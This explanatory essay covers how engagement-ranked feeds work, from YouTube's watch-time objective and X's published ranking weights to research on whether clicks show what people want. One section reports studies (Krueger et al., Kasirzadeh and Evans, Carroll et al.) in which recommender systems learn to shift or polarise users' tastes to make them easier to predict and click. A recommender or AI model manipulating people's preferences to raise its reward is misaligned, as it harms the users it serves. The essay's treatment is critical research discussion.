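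Facebook made further changes in 2015 and early 2016, when it began to take account of how long users spent on stories, as Fortune recounts. In August 2016, Facebook said in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) that publishers were still relying on clickbait headlines, and announced another update. According to Poynter (2016), the update targeted headlines that "intentionally leave out crucial information".

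### How publishers adapted

Some publishers tested headlines the way platforms tested feeds. Upworthy, an American site known for emotional stories that spread on Facebook, wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to readers at random and kept the most successful one. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used Upworthy's records to measure which words attract clicks. It analysed about 105,000 versions of the site's stories, which readers had seen more than 370 million times. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it.

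That effect is small and would raise a click rate of 1.5% to a little over 1.53%. Because Upworthy assigned the headlines at random, the difference can't be due to gloomier stories being more newsworthy. But the result comes from one site with an unusual style, and newspaper readers may respond differently.

Publishers that relied on a platform for readers could lose them whenever it changed its ranking. O'Donovan (2014) called Facebook's first clickbait update bad news for publishers that had been making money from clickbait. Advertising systems sometimes worked against Facebook's efforts to demote clickbait. In 2015, Facebook launched Instant Articles, a faster way to read articles inside its app, with a handful of American and European publishers. MIT Technology Review (2021) later found that Facebook and Google were paying millions of dollars in advertising revenue to clickbait publishers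 around the world.

### From views to watch time

YouTube had the same trouble with thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise a video. Until 2012 it chose recommendations to get more views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks even if people quickly stopped watching. YouTube gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example when it explained why it was changing its approach. It would now favour videos that increased total viewing time, including time spent on the videos people watched afterwards. The change reached suggested videos first and search results later in the year, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

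Views fell, as YouTube had intended. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that average viewing time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, although total time spent on the site was then down. Some makers of misleading videos lost their income. Cristos Goodrow of YouTube told Business Insider about a caller who had quit his job to make such videos and now feared he couldn't pay his mortgage. According to YouTube's own account in VideoNuze, total watch time later grew by 50% a year. That growth is weak evidence of the change's effect, because nobody knows how much watch time would have grown under the old objective.

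By 2016 YouTube was using watch time to train its recommendation models. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes one neural network that finds candidate videos and another that ranks them. The ranking is based on expected watch time per showing, because ranking by click-through rate often promotes deceptive videos that viewers don't finish (*Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)*, 2017).

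The training method was a variant of logistic regression, long the standard tool for predicting ad clicks. Ordinary logistic regression counts every click equally. YouTube's version weights each click by the time the user then spent watching, as *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), another summary of the paper, describes. Take two invented videos, each shown 1,000 times:

| Video | Clicks | Average minutes watched | Total minutes |
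|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate thumbnail | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Misleading thumbnail | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

A click model scores the misleading video twice as high as the accurate one. In the weighted version, the accurate video has 200 weighted clicks against 950 showings without a click, a ratio of about 0.21. The misleading one has 50 against 900, or about 0.06. As long as clicks are rare, these ratios stay close to the true average watch times per showing, which here are 0.20 and 0.05 minutes. A small change to a click predictor therefore lets the network rank videos by expected watch time.

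The new objective corrected a real fault, but YouTube claimed more for it than the evidence supported. The company said that more viewing was a sign that people were happier with what they had found. This is often true, and it is a better guess than treating every click as a success. But a four-minute video that explains how to fix a tap would score lower than a twenty-minute one that leaves the explanation until the end, if people watched it all. YouTube later added viewer satisfaction surveys to its ranking.

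## How does a feed turn predicted reactions into a ranking?

By 2016 YouTube could rank videos by a single quantity, expected watch time. A social network has to compare posts that attract different reactions, such as a photograph that many people will like and a complaint that a few will argue about. Most ranked feeds do this with a formula of the following kind:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

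Each *p* is the predicted probability that this user will react to this post in a particular way, and each *w* is the weight the company gives that reaction. Likes and replies have positive weights, while unwelcome reactions, such as reporting the post, have negative ones. Because nobody bids for unpaid posts, the company chooses the weights itself.

### One post's route through Facebook's feed

Three Facebook managers, Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?*, explained the system of the time through an imaginary user, Juan, whose friend Saanvi has posted a video of her morning run. The video reaches Juan's screen in five steps:

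1. It joins Juan's candidates because a friend posted it after his last visit. An older post can also qualify if Facebook ranked it for Juan earlier but he never scrolled down to it, or if he saw it and his friends have since started an interesting conversation about it.
2. Facebook runs "integrity" checks, which determine whether the post needs any special treatment.
3. A small, cheap model narrows the candidates to the 500 or so that larger models will assess.
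4. Those models predict Juan's reactions to the video, and the resulting score decides its place among the 500.
5. A last pass considers the posts together. If the video would appear straight after several others, Facebook may move it to keep the feed varied.

When the models in the fourth step score different posts highest, the weights determine which post comes first. Lada and colleagues wrote that Facebook used surveys to find out which actions people considered meaningful, but they did not publish the weights.

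### Twitter's formula of 2023

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, along with the weights. It released the weights separately because it changed them too often to keep them in the code. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, this was the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula.

Twitter soon revised the published file. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing interpreted the first version as making one reply worth 27 retweets. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online guide to the formula, lists the later weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the revised penalties as −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

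Suppose that the models have made these predictions for two posts (the percentages are invented, and the example leaves out all other reactions):

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.1175 |
| B | 2% | 3% | 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.415 |

B ranks well above A, although the user is five times as likely to like A. Now suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that the user will report B. This subtracts 369 × 0.001, or 0.369, from B's score and leaves it at 0.046, well below A's. Even about a 0.08% chance of a report would put A first.

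Such small probabilities are difficult to estimate, and the ranking is sensitive to errors in them. Calibration matters here too, because a uniform error doesn't cancel out as it can in an ad auction. If a feed's reply estimates are all 50% too high while its like estimates are correct, the feed ranks posts as though replies had a weight of 20.25 instead of 13.5.

### How to read a weight

Likes are much more common than replies, and a rare reaction needs a large weight to affect the ranking much. So Twitter's weighting doesn't necessarily mean that it considered a reply 27 times as valuable as a like. If the average post had a 5.4% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, for example, each reaction would add 0.027 to its score, and replies would be about as influential as likes overall. A post that is unusually likely to get replies still gains a lot, as B does.

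In August 2026 X, as Twitter is now called, published newer weights, with 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a detailed reading of the published code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will react, and that this part of the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post already has. A second misreading became popular when people divided one weight by the other and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. A hundred reports from other people lower a post's score for Juan only if they change the model's estimate of what Juan will do, although the reports may also affect moderation.

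Multiplying every weight by the same positive number would leave the order of the posts unchanged, so only the weights' relative sizes matter. X's penalty for a report in August 2026 was smaller than Twitter's in 2023, but the weight of a reply had fallen proportionally further, from 13.5 to 5. With the newer weights, A scores 0.075 and B scores 0.16 before accounting for any risk of a report. The same 0.1% risk lowers B's score to −0.074, whereas the 2023 formula left it slightly above zero.

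### X's system in 2026

X rebuilt the models that supply the predictions. Its ranker is now a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. X adapted it from the published code of Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A language model predicts the next word in a sequence, whereas X's ranker predicts how a user will react to a candidate post, based on what that user has liked, replied to and shared.

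Candidate posts come from accounts the user follows and from a search of everyone else's posts. For the search, one network turns the user into a list of numbers and another does the same for each post. The system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to get a score. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the first reflecting football and the second local politics. A football fan with (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.74 with a match report at (0.8, 0.2) but only 0.18 with a council story at (0.1, 0.9), so the match report is much more likely to become a candidate.

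X (2026) says in its notes on the code that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature". Engineers no longer have to tell the model, for instance, that a user often replies to a certain friend, because the model can learn this from the user's past activity. But people at X still choose the weights. The notes list 15 predicted reactions, of which four are negative (marking a post as "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting). The newer code has more. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions, while Mick counts 31 scores in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a log of the changes up to early December.

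Some of the published weights over time are:

| Reaction | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply to a friend's post | 13.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Reply to another post | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

In the table, a "friend" is someone the user follows and who follows them back, and the 2026 bonus applies only to friends' original posts. The 2023 figure for "not interested" is the weight for negative feedback in general. The penalty for "not interested" was larger in December than in August, as Mick says, but it shrank slightly relative to a like, from about 86 times as large to 79, because the weight of a like rose faster.

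The 2026 formula also rewards the time a user is likely to spend looking at a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay had praised Twitter's 2023 formula for apparently leaving this out, on the grounds that people can't help staring at some posts they would never choose to share. The new weight is only 0.004 per predicted second, but if the formula uses plain seconds, a predicted ten seconds adds 0.04, almost as much as a 10% chance of a like.

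### From the score to the screen

The transformer scores each candidate without reference to the others. This makes the scores stable, so X can store them and reuse them if the user refreshes the feed within three minutes. But it also means that a post's score doesn't change when nine other candidates say the same thing. Later steps have to handle this repetition, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces several of those steps.

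If post B comes from an account that the user doesn't follow, X multiplies its score by 0.75, which lowers it from 0.16 to 0.12. If the feed also has a higher-scoring post from the same author, X multiplies B's score by a further 0.625, which lowers it to 0.075, the same as A's. A third post by that author would keep about 44% of its score, and this rule always leaves a post with at least 25%. If B instead came from a friend, the reply bonus would raise its score to 0.61. If B's total were negative, X would move it into a narrow range just above zero, below every post with a positive total.

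Another rule can lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. This gives new authors a chance to build a record, much as the uncertainty bonus did for new articles at Yahoo.

X then selects 50 posts, of which about 35 reach the screen. It selects extra posts because some may fail a final set of visibility checks, for example because software has labelled them as spam. The checks are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so X may refuse to recommend a post that the author's followers can still see. Finally, X inserts the advertisements and may rearrange the other posts so that no advertisement appears next to unsuitable material.

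### Who sets the weights

A company can change a weight to deal with a particular problem, as X did when it added a bonus for predicted replies to friends' posts. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in the feed, because angry replies led the system to show people more posts of the same kind. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts. The boost in the published code is only fourfold, because it adds 15 to the ordinary weight of 5.

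Companies usually compare weights in A/B tests, for example by trying a reply weight of 5 against one of 8. The weight that does better on time spent and retention becomes the default, and the next test starts from that weight.

A weight can also affect the people who write posts. When the feed shows a post to more people, its author usually gets more likes and replies, and may come back more often. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2024) tested this in a field experiment on Twitter that showed some users' posts more often. Most authors didn't change their behaviour significantly, but some spent substantially more time on the platform. A company that measures only how readers respond would miss this effect, and one that measures total use has a reason to favour posts whose authors will respond to attention.

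A/B tests make it difficult to infer a company's aims from its formula. The formula can include predicted survey answers and heavy penalties for unwelcome posts even if the company uses the tests to choose the version with the most engagement. Suppose a network tests two weights for a term that predicts whether users will say a post was worth their time. With the larger weight, 65% of users say their feed is worth their time and the average visit lasts 30 minutes. With the smaller one, the figures are 60% and 31 minutes. If managers choose by visit length, they will pick the smaller weight, and the survey term will stay in the formula only to the extent that it keeps people on the service.

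Penalties leave the same doubt about what a company is optimising for. People who keep seeing posts they want to report may leave, so a company interested only in time spent would probably penalise those posts too. To settle the question, we would need to know which test results lead the company to keep a change, and neither the 2023 formula nor the 2026 weights show that.

### What X has published

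X released the code for its new system in January 2026, and Musk promised to repeat this every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X's notes gave the formula and listed the reactions, but omitted the weights. helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* pointed out that the weights were in a separate module that X had left out. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the release was of little use to anyone trying to understand how X works.

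The 15 May release added a small trained model and a program for running it, so that outsiders could see the system turn a user's history into a ranking. It also added code for classifying posts and placing advertisements, but still left out the production weights.

X published its production weights on 13 August and has since published several changes to them. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which carries a report by TechCrunch, says the release included the parameters for weighting different signals and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger. X also began to let people who had posted at least ten times in the past month download a file showing any labels it had applied to their account or posts. This partly fills a gap in the 2023 release, which omitted most of the software for detecting posts that break the rules.

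### What published code can't show

The records of user behaviour that train a ranking model are private. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that these records matter much more than the code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data. An outsider who has every weight but not Juan's history can't work out why Saanvi's video came first in Juan's feed.

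Publishing code also doesn't prove that the company's servers run it. In July 2026 Musk promised to release all of X's code and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Mick found that by December X was labelling posts that fish for replies, and that the code contained a rule to ignore predicted replies when ranking them, but the final setting that turns the rule on wasn't public. Mick guessed that it was on, which is reasonable given that the rest of the machinery was running, but without such a review nobody outside X can confirm it. Different users may also have different weights on the same day because of A/B tests.

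The effect of a weight on what people see is also hard to predict from the code. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four, but this didn't mean two to four times as many readers. Doubling a score might move one post from second place to first, and another from three-hundredth to fiftieth, where the user may still never reach it. Any extra readers' reactions to the post then become new training data.

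The code confirms that X raised the reply weight for friends' posts, but it doesn't show whether this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, as Bier claims. Checking that would require an experiment or records of what users saw before and after the change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. They found effects on both engagement and political opinions that nobody could have predicted from the formula alone.

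## Do clicks show what people want?

When YouTube began to reward watch time in 2012, it said that longer viewing was a sign of happier viewers. The argument relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. This is a reasonable argument, because watching a video takes time that the viewer could have spent on something else, while telling a survey that you love documentaries takes no effort. People can also stop using a feed they dislike, so if they keep coming back, the simplest explanation is that they get something out of it.

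### What the Netflix studies measured

Two recent studies, by researchers who worked for Netflix, support this view up to a point. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model of how two million American subscribers chose among about 7,000 titles. They estimated that engagement would have fallen by 4% with the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier, by 12% with recommendations based on popularity, and by 16% with random ones. The study didn't test these alternatives on live subscribers, but the model's predictions of how viewers switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with estimates from a randomised experiment.

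The model also helps assess whether people watch whatever Netflix puts in front of them. Viewers who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than an average viewer who isn't. Just showing them the title explained only 6.8% of that difference. About 51% came from their existing tastes, and about 42% arose because the recommendation changed their choices more than it would have changed the average viewer's. That 42% probably mostly reflects good matching, but a recommender that found the most easily tempted viewers would produce the same figure.

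The other study, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), is an experiment covering 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days, from February to April 2025. Netflix froze the recommender for a control group and gave everyone else each improvement as it came out. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37%, or about 13 seconds a day for somebody who watches an hour a day. Plays rose by 0.62%, and subscribers tried 1.2% more different titles and watched something on 0.21% more days. The effects are small, but they come from only two months of routine engineering.

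Subscribers with the newer recommender also watched 1.3% more titles for at least 45 minutes (or to the end, if shorter) and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But a smaller share of their plays reached 30 minutes or earned a thumbs-up, and the shares that reached 15 or 45 minutes showed no clear change. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra plays were of marginal titles that people would otherwise have skipped.

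Both studies measure consumption, and neither shows whether people were better off for watching more. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value of recommendations to users. In the experimental paper's model, people can watch more without being better off. The model gives every recommended title a bonus that makes the viewer more likely to choose it, so a viewer may play something when they would otherwise have preferred to switch off. The viewer gains if the bonus represents time saved on searching, but may be worse off if it only reflects the title's place on the screen.

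In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) argue that a good recommendation should leave people better off than their next-best alternative. Viewing records don't show what that alternative was. This is less of a problem in shops, where a purchase suggests that the buyer valued the item at more than its price. Uğurel and Yabe cite a field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues at the furniture retailer Wayfair, which found that personalised rankings brought shoppers substantial gains compared with a list of best-sellers, although some shoppers gained much more than others. Netflix subscribers pay nothing extra for another episode, so their viewing doesn't provide the same evidence of value.

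### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more, or may wish the host would take it away. A host who goes by behaviour alone will refill it in both cases. They assume a company whose only aim is to make its users happy, and ask how it could still go wrong.

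In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still wants more. While it does, each item is worth *v* to it on average. Every item also takes up time that would be worth 1 elsewhere.

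The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each of them brings a net gain of *v* − 1. After that the user would like to leave, but can't do so until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. If *p* is 80%, there is an 80% chance of one unwanted item, a 64% chance of a second, and so on, which adds up to an average of four. The general formula is *p*/(1 − *p*), and each unwanted item costs the user 1. This gives:

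average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net value = (*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*)

Here are three invented feeds, all with *v* set to 1.5:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 10 | 1 | 11 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| B | 90% | 80% | 10 | 4 | 14 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| C | 92.3% | 50% | 13 | 1 | 14 | 6.5 − 1 = 5.5 |

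People stay on feed B for three more items than on feed A but get a quarter of the value. They stay on feed C as long as on B, but only because C stays interesting for longer, and they end up better off than on A. If the company tested B and C against A and measured session length, B and C would look equally good.

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if it expects a net gain. In feed B, five unwanted items would cancel out the benefit of the wanted ones, which happens when *p* reaches five in six, or about 83%. A company that raised *p* gradually would see the average session grow from 11 items to nearly 15, and then the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and point out that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

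The freedom to leave therefore protects people less than the revealed-preference argument suggests. It stops a feed from being worse than nothing, but users of feed B stay even though feed A would give them four times as much. When the company can change only *p*, setting it to make sessions as long as possible leaves the user with a net value of zero. This protection also depends on people being able to predict how a session will turn out. Someone who plans to spend ten minutes on a feed every night but spends an hour may keep using it even though it makes them worse off.

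### When longer sessions are a good sign

In the model, engagement is a good guide when *p* is zero. Users then leave as soon as they have had enough, so longer sessions caused by a higher *q* mean happier users. More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length comes close to maximising users' welfare if no item makes it very hard to stop and all items are about equally valuable. If items differ in value, engagement can mislead even when users have no impulsive self, because a slow explanation keeps people longer than a quick one.

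Appealing to impulse is not always bad, since gripping material is often more enjoyable on reflection too. Suppose a feed has *q* at 90%, and raising *p* from zero to 50% and then 90% also raises the value of each item from 1.5 to 1.75 and then 1.95. The net value rises from 5 to 6.5 and then falls to 0.5, while the average session grows from 10 items to 11 and then 19. A company that looked only at session length would raise *p* well past the point where net value is highest.

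Asking people how they felt about a session can help, but comparing answers within a single feed can mislead. Among feed B's sessions of more than about nine items, the longer ones are more valuable on average, because in most of them the user wanted to continue. A survey that found this pattern might reassure the company even though B is worse than A. Randomly assigning users to the two feeds and comparing their average answers would reveal the problem.

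This shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. There is some evidence that people are divided in this way. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) cites a study by Milkman and colleagues of Quickflix, a DVD rental service. The study found differences between the films customers put in their queues and the order in which they watched them.

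### Why recommending worthy things can fail

If clicks favour tempting items, recommending what is best for people may not solve the problem, because they may still not choose it. One of the three researchers behind *Recommendation and Temptation* once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

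Their model gives each item an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. People choose according to a weighted average of the two. They can also choose something outside the service. The table uses invented values and a user who gives temptation three-quarters of the weight:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
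|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Popular-science programme | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 3 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Online gambling, elsewhere | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |

If a service recommends only the documentary, the user gambles instead and gets an enrichment of zero. The cat video, which a system trained on clicks would choose, gives an enrichment of 3. The science programme is the best recommendation because it gives 6 and is tempting enough to keep the user from gambling. But if the service also shows the cat video, the user will pick that. An extra recommendation can therefore do harm, unlike in standard models, where people always choose what is best for them.

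The best recommendation also depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. For a student who should be revising for an exam, it may be something dull, or nothing at all. A company that earns money from attention has little reason to make that choice, even if it knows about the exam.

Anwar and colleagues proved that their strategy is the best possible when the service knows everything about its users except which alternative is available at that moment. In a simulation with 1,000 users and 250 items, it also did better than recommending by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone, even when the system had to estimate the users' tastes. When the service's items were more enriching than the alternatives, clicks worked better than ratings, for the same reason as in the gambling example.

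The simulated users followed the model's own assumptions about how people behave, so these results don't show how well the strategy would work on real people. Another test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the site had no records of which films people had been recommended and which they had chosen, so the researchers simulated both. They also note that the model suits Netflix and YouTube better than social feeds, where people take in a post almost as soon as it appears.

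### Inferring value from behaviour

Companies can't directly observe whether a post enriches someone or what that person would want on reflection. Milli and colleagues tried to estimate a related quantity from Twitter's records: whether a user valued a post. They treated this as a hidden yes-or-no fact, and behaviour such as clicks and replies as evidence of it. Their method estimates the probability that the user valued the post, given everything the user did, and uses this in place of hand-picked weights.

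The estimate needs one kind of behaviour whose meaning is known in advance. Milli and colleagues used the "See less often" button on Twitter's notifications and assumed that nobody clicks it on a post they value. In a simplified example with invented counts, people click the button on 2% of the posts they don't value. If 10,000 posts that they replied to received 14 of these clicks, about 700 of the posts were unwanted, because 14 is 2% of 700, and the other 93% were valued. If 10,000 videos that they watched received 46, about 2,300 were unwanted and 77% were valued. The model's actual results, from three days of Twitter data, were 93% for replying, 77% for watching a video and 65% for clicking on a post.

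The method makes three formal assumptions about the button:

1. Clicks on it carry information about value, whatever else the user has done.
2. Clicking it doesn't affect the other recorded behaviour. This is reasonable if it is usually the last thing that people do with a post.
3. Once somebody has clicked it, knowing whether they opened the post first adds nothing about its value.

The researchers also had to assume what share of the content was valuable to begin with. They used half for notifications chosen by an algorithm and zero for notifications sent at random. They describe this part of the method as suitable for a rough estimate.

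The results depend heavily on which behaviours the model links together. In an earlier version, a click lowered the estimated chance that a user valued a post from 50% to 32%. The researchers realised that people often open a post to find out what it is and only then click "See less often". When they added that connection to the model, the estimated chance after a click rose to 65%. The correction makes sense, but they found the fault because the first results looked wrong, and they might have missed a less obvious one.

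The figure for replies may be such a case. The calculation assumes that people who dislike a post are equally likely to click the button whether or not they have replied to it. If some people write an angry reply instead of clicking the button, replies will look more valuable than they are. Other positive signals are ambiguous too. Milli and colleagues point out that people sometimes "favourite" a post to bookmark it or to end a conversation. They recommend interviews, surveys and checks on whether users complain or leave, but in their own evaluation they checked only whether the model's results fitted together sensibly.

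### How a system can gain by changing its users

The models so far treat people's tastes as fixed. But a recommender meant to predict clicks can also improve its score by making people easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe how it could do this by changing what its users are interested in or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

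Ordinary training mostly doesn't teach a model to make its later predictions easier, because it rewards only the accuracy of current ones. Krueger and colleagues tested this on a simple task where a deliberately bad prediction made a later quantity easier to predict. With ordinary training, the model didn't learn to do this. They then added an outer loop, which trained several copies of the system side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. With enough copies, the system often learned to give up current accuracy to make later predictions easier, although its stated objective hadn't changed.

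The researchers found a similar effect in a simulated news service. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate and made readers' interests change faster and further. The simulation was designed so that seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic. The result is therefore not evidence that real readers change this way, but it shows that the training method can affect how much a system exploits such changes. A/B tests may work as an outer loop too. If engineers keep whichever version has the best figures after a month, they may be selecting it partly for how it has changed its users.

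Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the actions that bring the most reward over a whole sequence. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, write that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use it. They define user tampering as manipulating a person's opinions through recommendations as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement. Their causal diagram traces a path from a recommendation to the user's opinions, and from there to later clicks, which the system counts as reward. In their simulation, a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that later political posts would get clicks more reliably.

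Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured what simulated users lose when this happens. They scored each recommender's choices by the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random items. The random items were meant to approximate having no recommender.

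| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system in the table looks best when judged only by whether people like what they now see, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by people's original tastes. The penalty removed most of the damage but reduced engagement somewhat. The short-term system also changed people's tastes, though less, so avoiding reinforcement learning wouldn't completely solve the problem.

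As in the news simulation, the researchers chose conditions that rewarded changing people. Users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real settings may not have this property, and wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured".

The causal diagrams and simulations show that a system could learn to change its users to serve its objective, but not that any deployed system has done so. Evidence that a feed affects opinions, such as the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, doesn't settle this either, because a feed can change people's views as a side effect of showing them posts they are likely to react to. To show tampering, an experiment would have to find that the system favours certain posts because of how they will change the user's later behaviour. One test would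 be to randomly assign people to versions of the same recommender that optimise for the short term or the long term, and see whether the long-term version changes their interests more, in directions that make them easier to satisfy.

### Which preferences should count?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, and people can reasonably object to this. Considered choices may be mistaken, as the order for *Lawrence of Arabia* was for about four months. They may also reflect only what seems respectable. Someone may tell a survey that they want more foreign news because they think a well-informed person ought to want it, and then not miss it when the feed leaves it out.

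Anwar and colleagues partly allow for unreliable answers. In their model, temptation can affect ratings as well as choices, and they assume only that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. This is plausible because rating usually takes more thought than clicking. They also cite a test on Twitter in which users were more satisfied with political posts selected by their stated preferences than with those selected for engagement. But the model does not account for ratings that people give to look serious, which reflect neither enrichment nor temptation.

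People's tastes also change, which makes the question harder. If we judge a feed by the tastes people had when they joined, we count it as harm when somebody comes to love opera. If we judge it by their current tastes, a system that has successfully manipulated them gets a perfect score. The comparison with random items avoids both problems, but nobody would choose a random feed as their ideal way to develop new interests. Krueger and colleagues suggest removing a system's incentive to change people instead of rewarding it for keeping them the same, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. This is the better aim, but their method, which moves each system between separate groups of users, worked on the simple tasks and failed in the simulated news service.

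Clicks can be an inadequate guide to what people want even if their considered preferences shouldn't always override their impulses. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing how long people want to spend on a service with how long they do spend. The gap is a useful warning, but minimising it would be a poor objective, because people who never open the app have no gap at all. Some services also let users set break reminders, which is a choice about the whole session rather than the next item. A company that relies on revealed preference has no good reason to count clicks as evidence of what users want but ignore the reminders they set.

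## Does engagement ranking favour divisive political posts?

Engagement ranking may put hostile political posts near the top of the feed, even though the formula has no term for political hostility. Readers may react more to these posts, and the formula ranks posts higher when they get more reactions. People who post may then notice what does well and write more of it. A company directly controls only the formula, so it matters how much the formula contributes compared with the behaviour of readers and people who post.

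The evidence is strongest for Twitter, where the ranked timeline contained angrier and more partisan posts than a chronological one did for the same users.

### Which political posts people share

Early studies counted certain kinds of words in posts. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) examined 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change for words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate". Each additional word of this kind was associated with 19% more retweets on gun control, 17% on same-sex marriage and 24% on climate change.

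Positive words can also be linked to wider sharing. Among tweets about same-sex marriage, most of which were positive, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer.

In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn objected that the usual statistical tests are badly suited to such large and noisy datasets. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) then repeated the analysis on 849,266 messages and found an increase of 15% per word. When they pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, the figure was 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). The association has held up, but the original average of 20% was probably too high.

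Mentioning political opponents was associated with a much larger increase. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words that refer to the poster's own side (the in-group) or the other side (the out-group), including politicians' names. Each out-group word was associated with about 67% more shares overall, 41% more for news outlets and 99% more for members of Congress. In-group words had no clear effect. On Facebook, each out-group word was also associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions.

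A post can mention the other side without attacking it. One of the most shared posts from the liberal news outlets simply reported that Donald Trump had been impeached, and it counts as an out-group post because it names him. Such a post may spread because the news is important. Shares also depend partly on the ranking, since a post shown to more people has more chances of being shared. These studies therefore can't separate people's reactions from the effect of the ranking.

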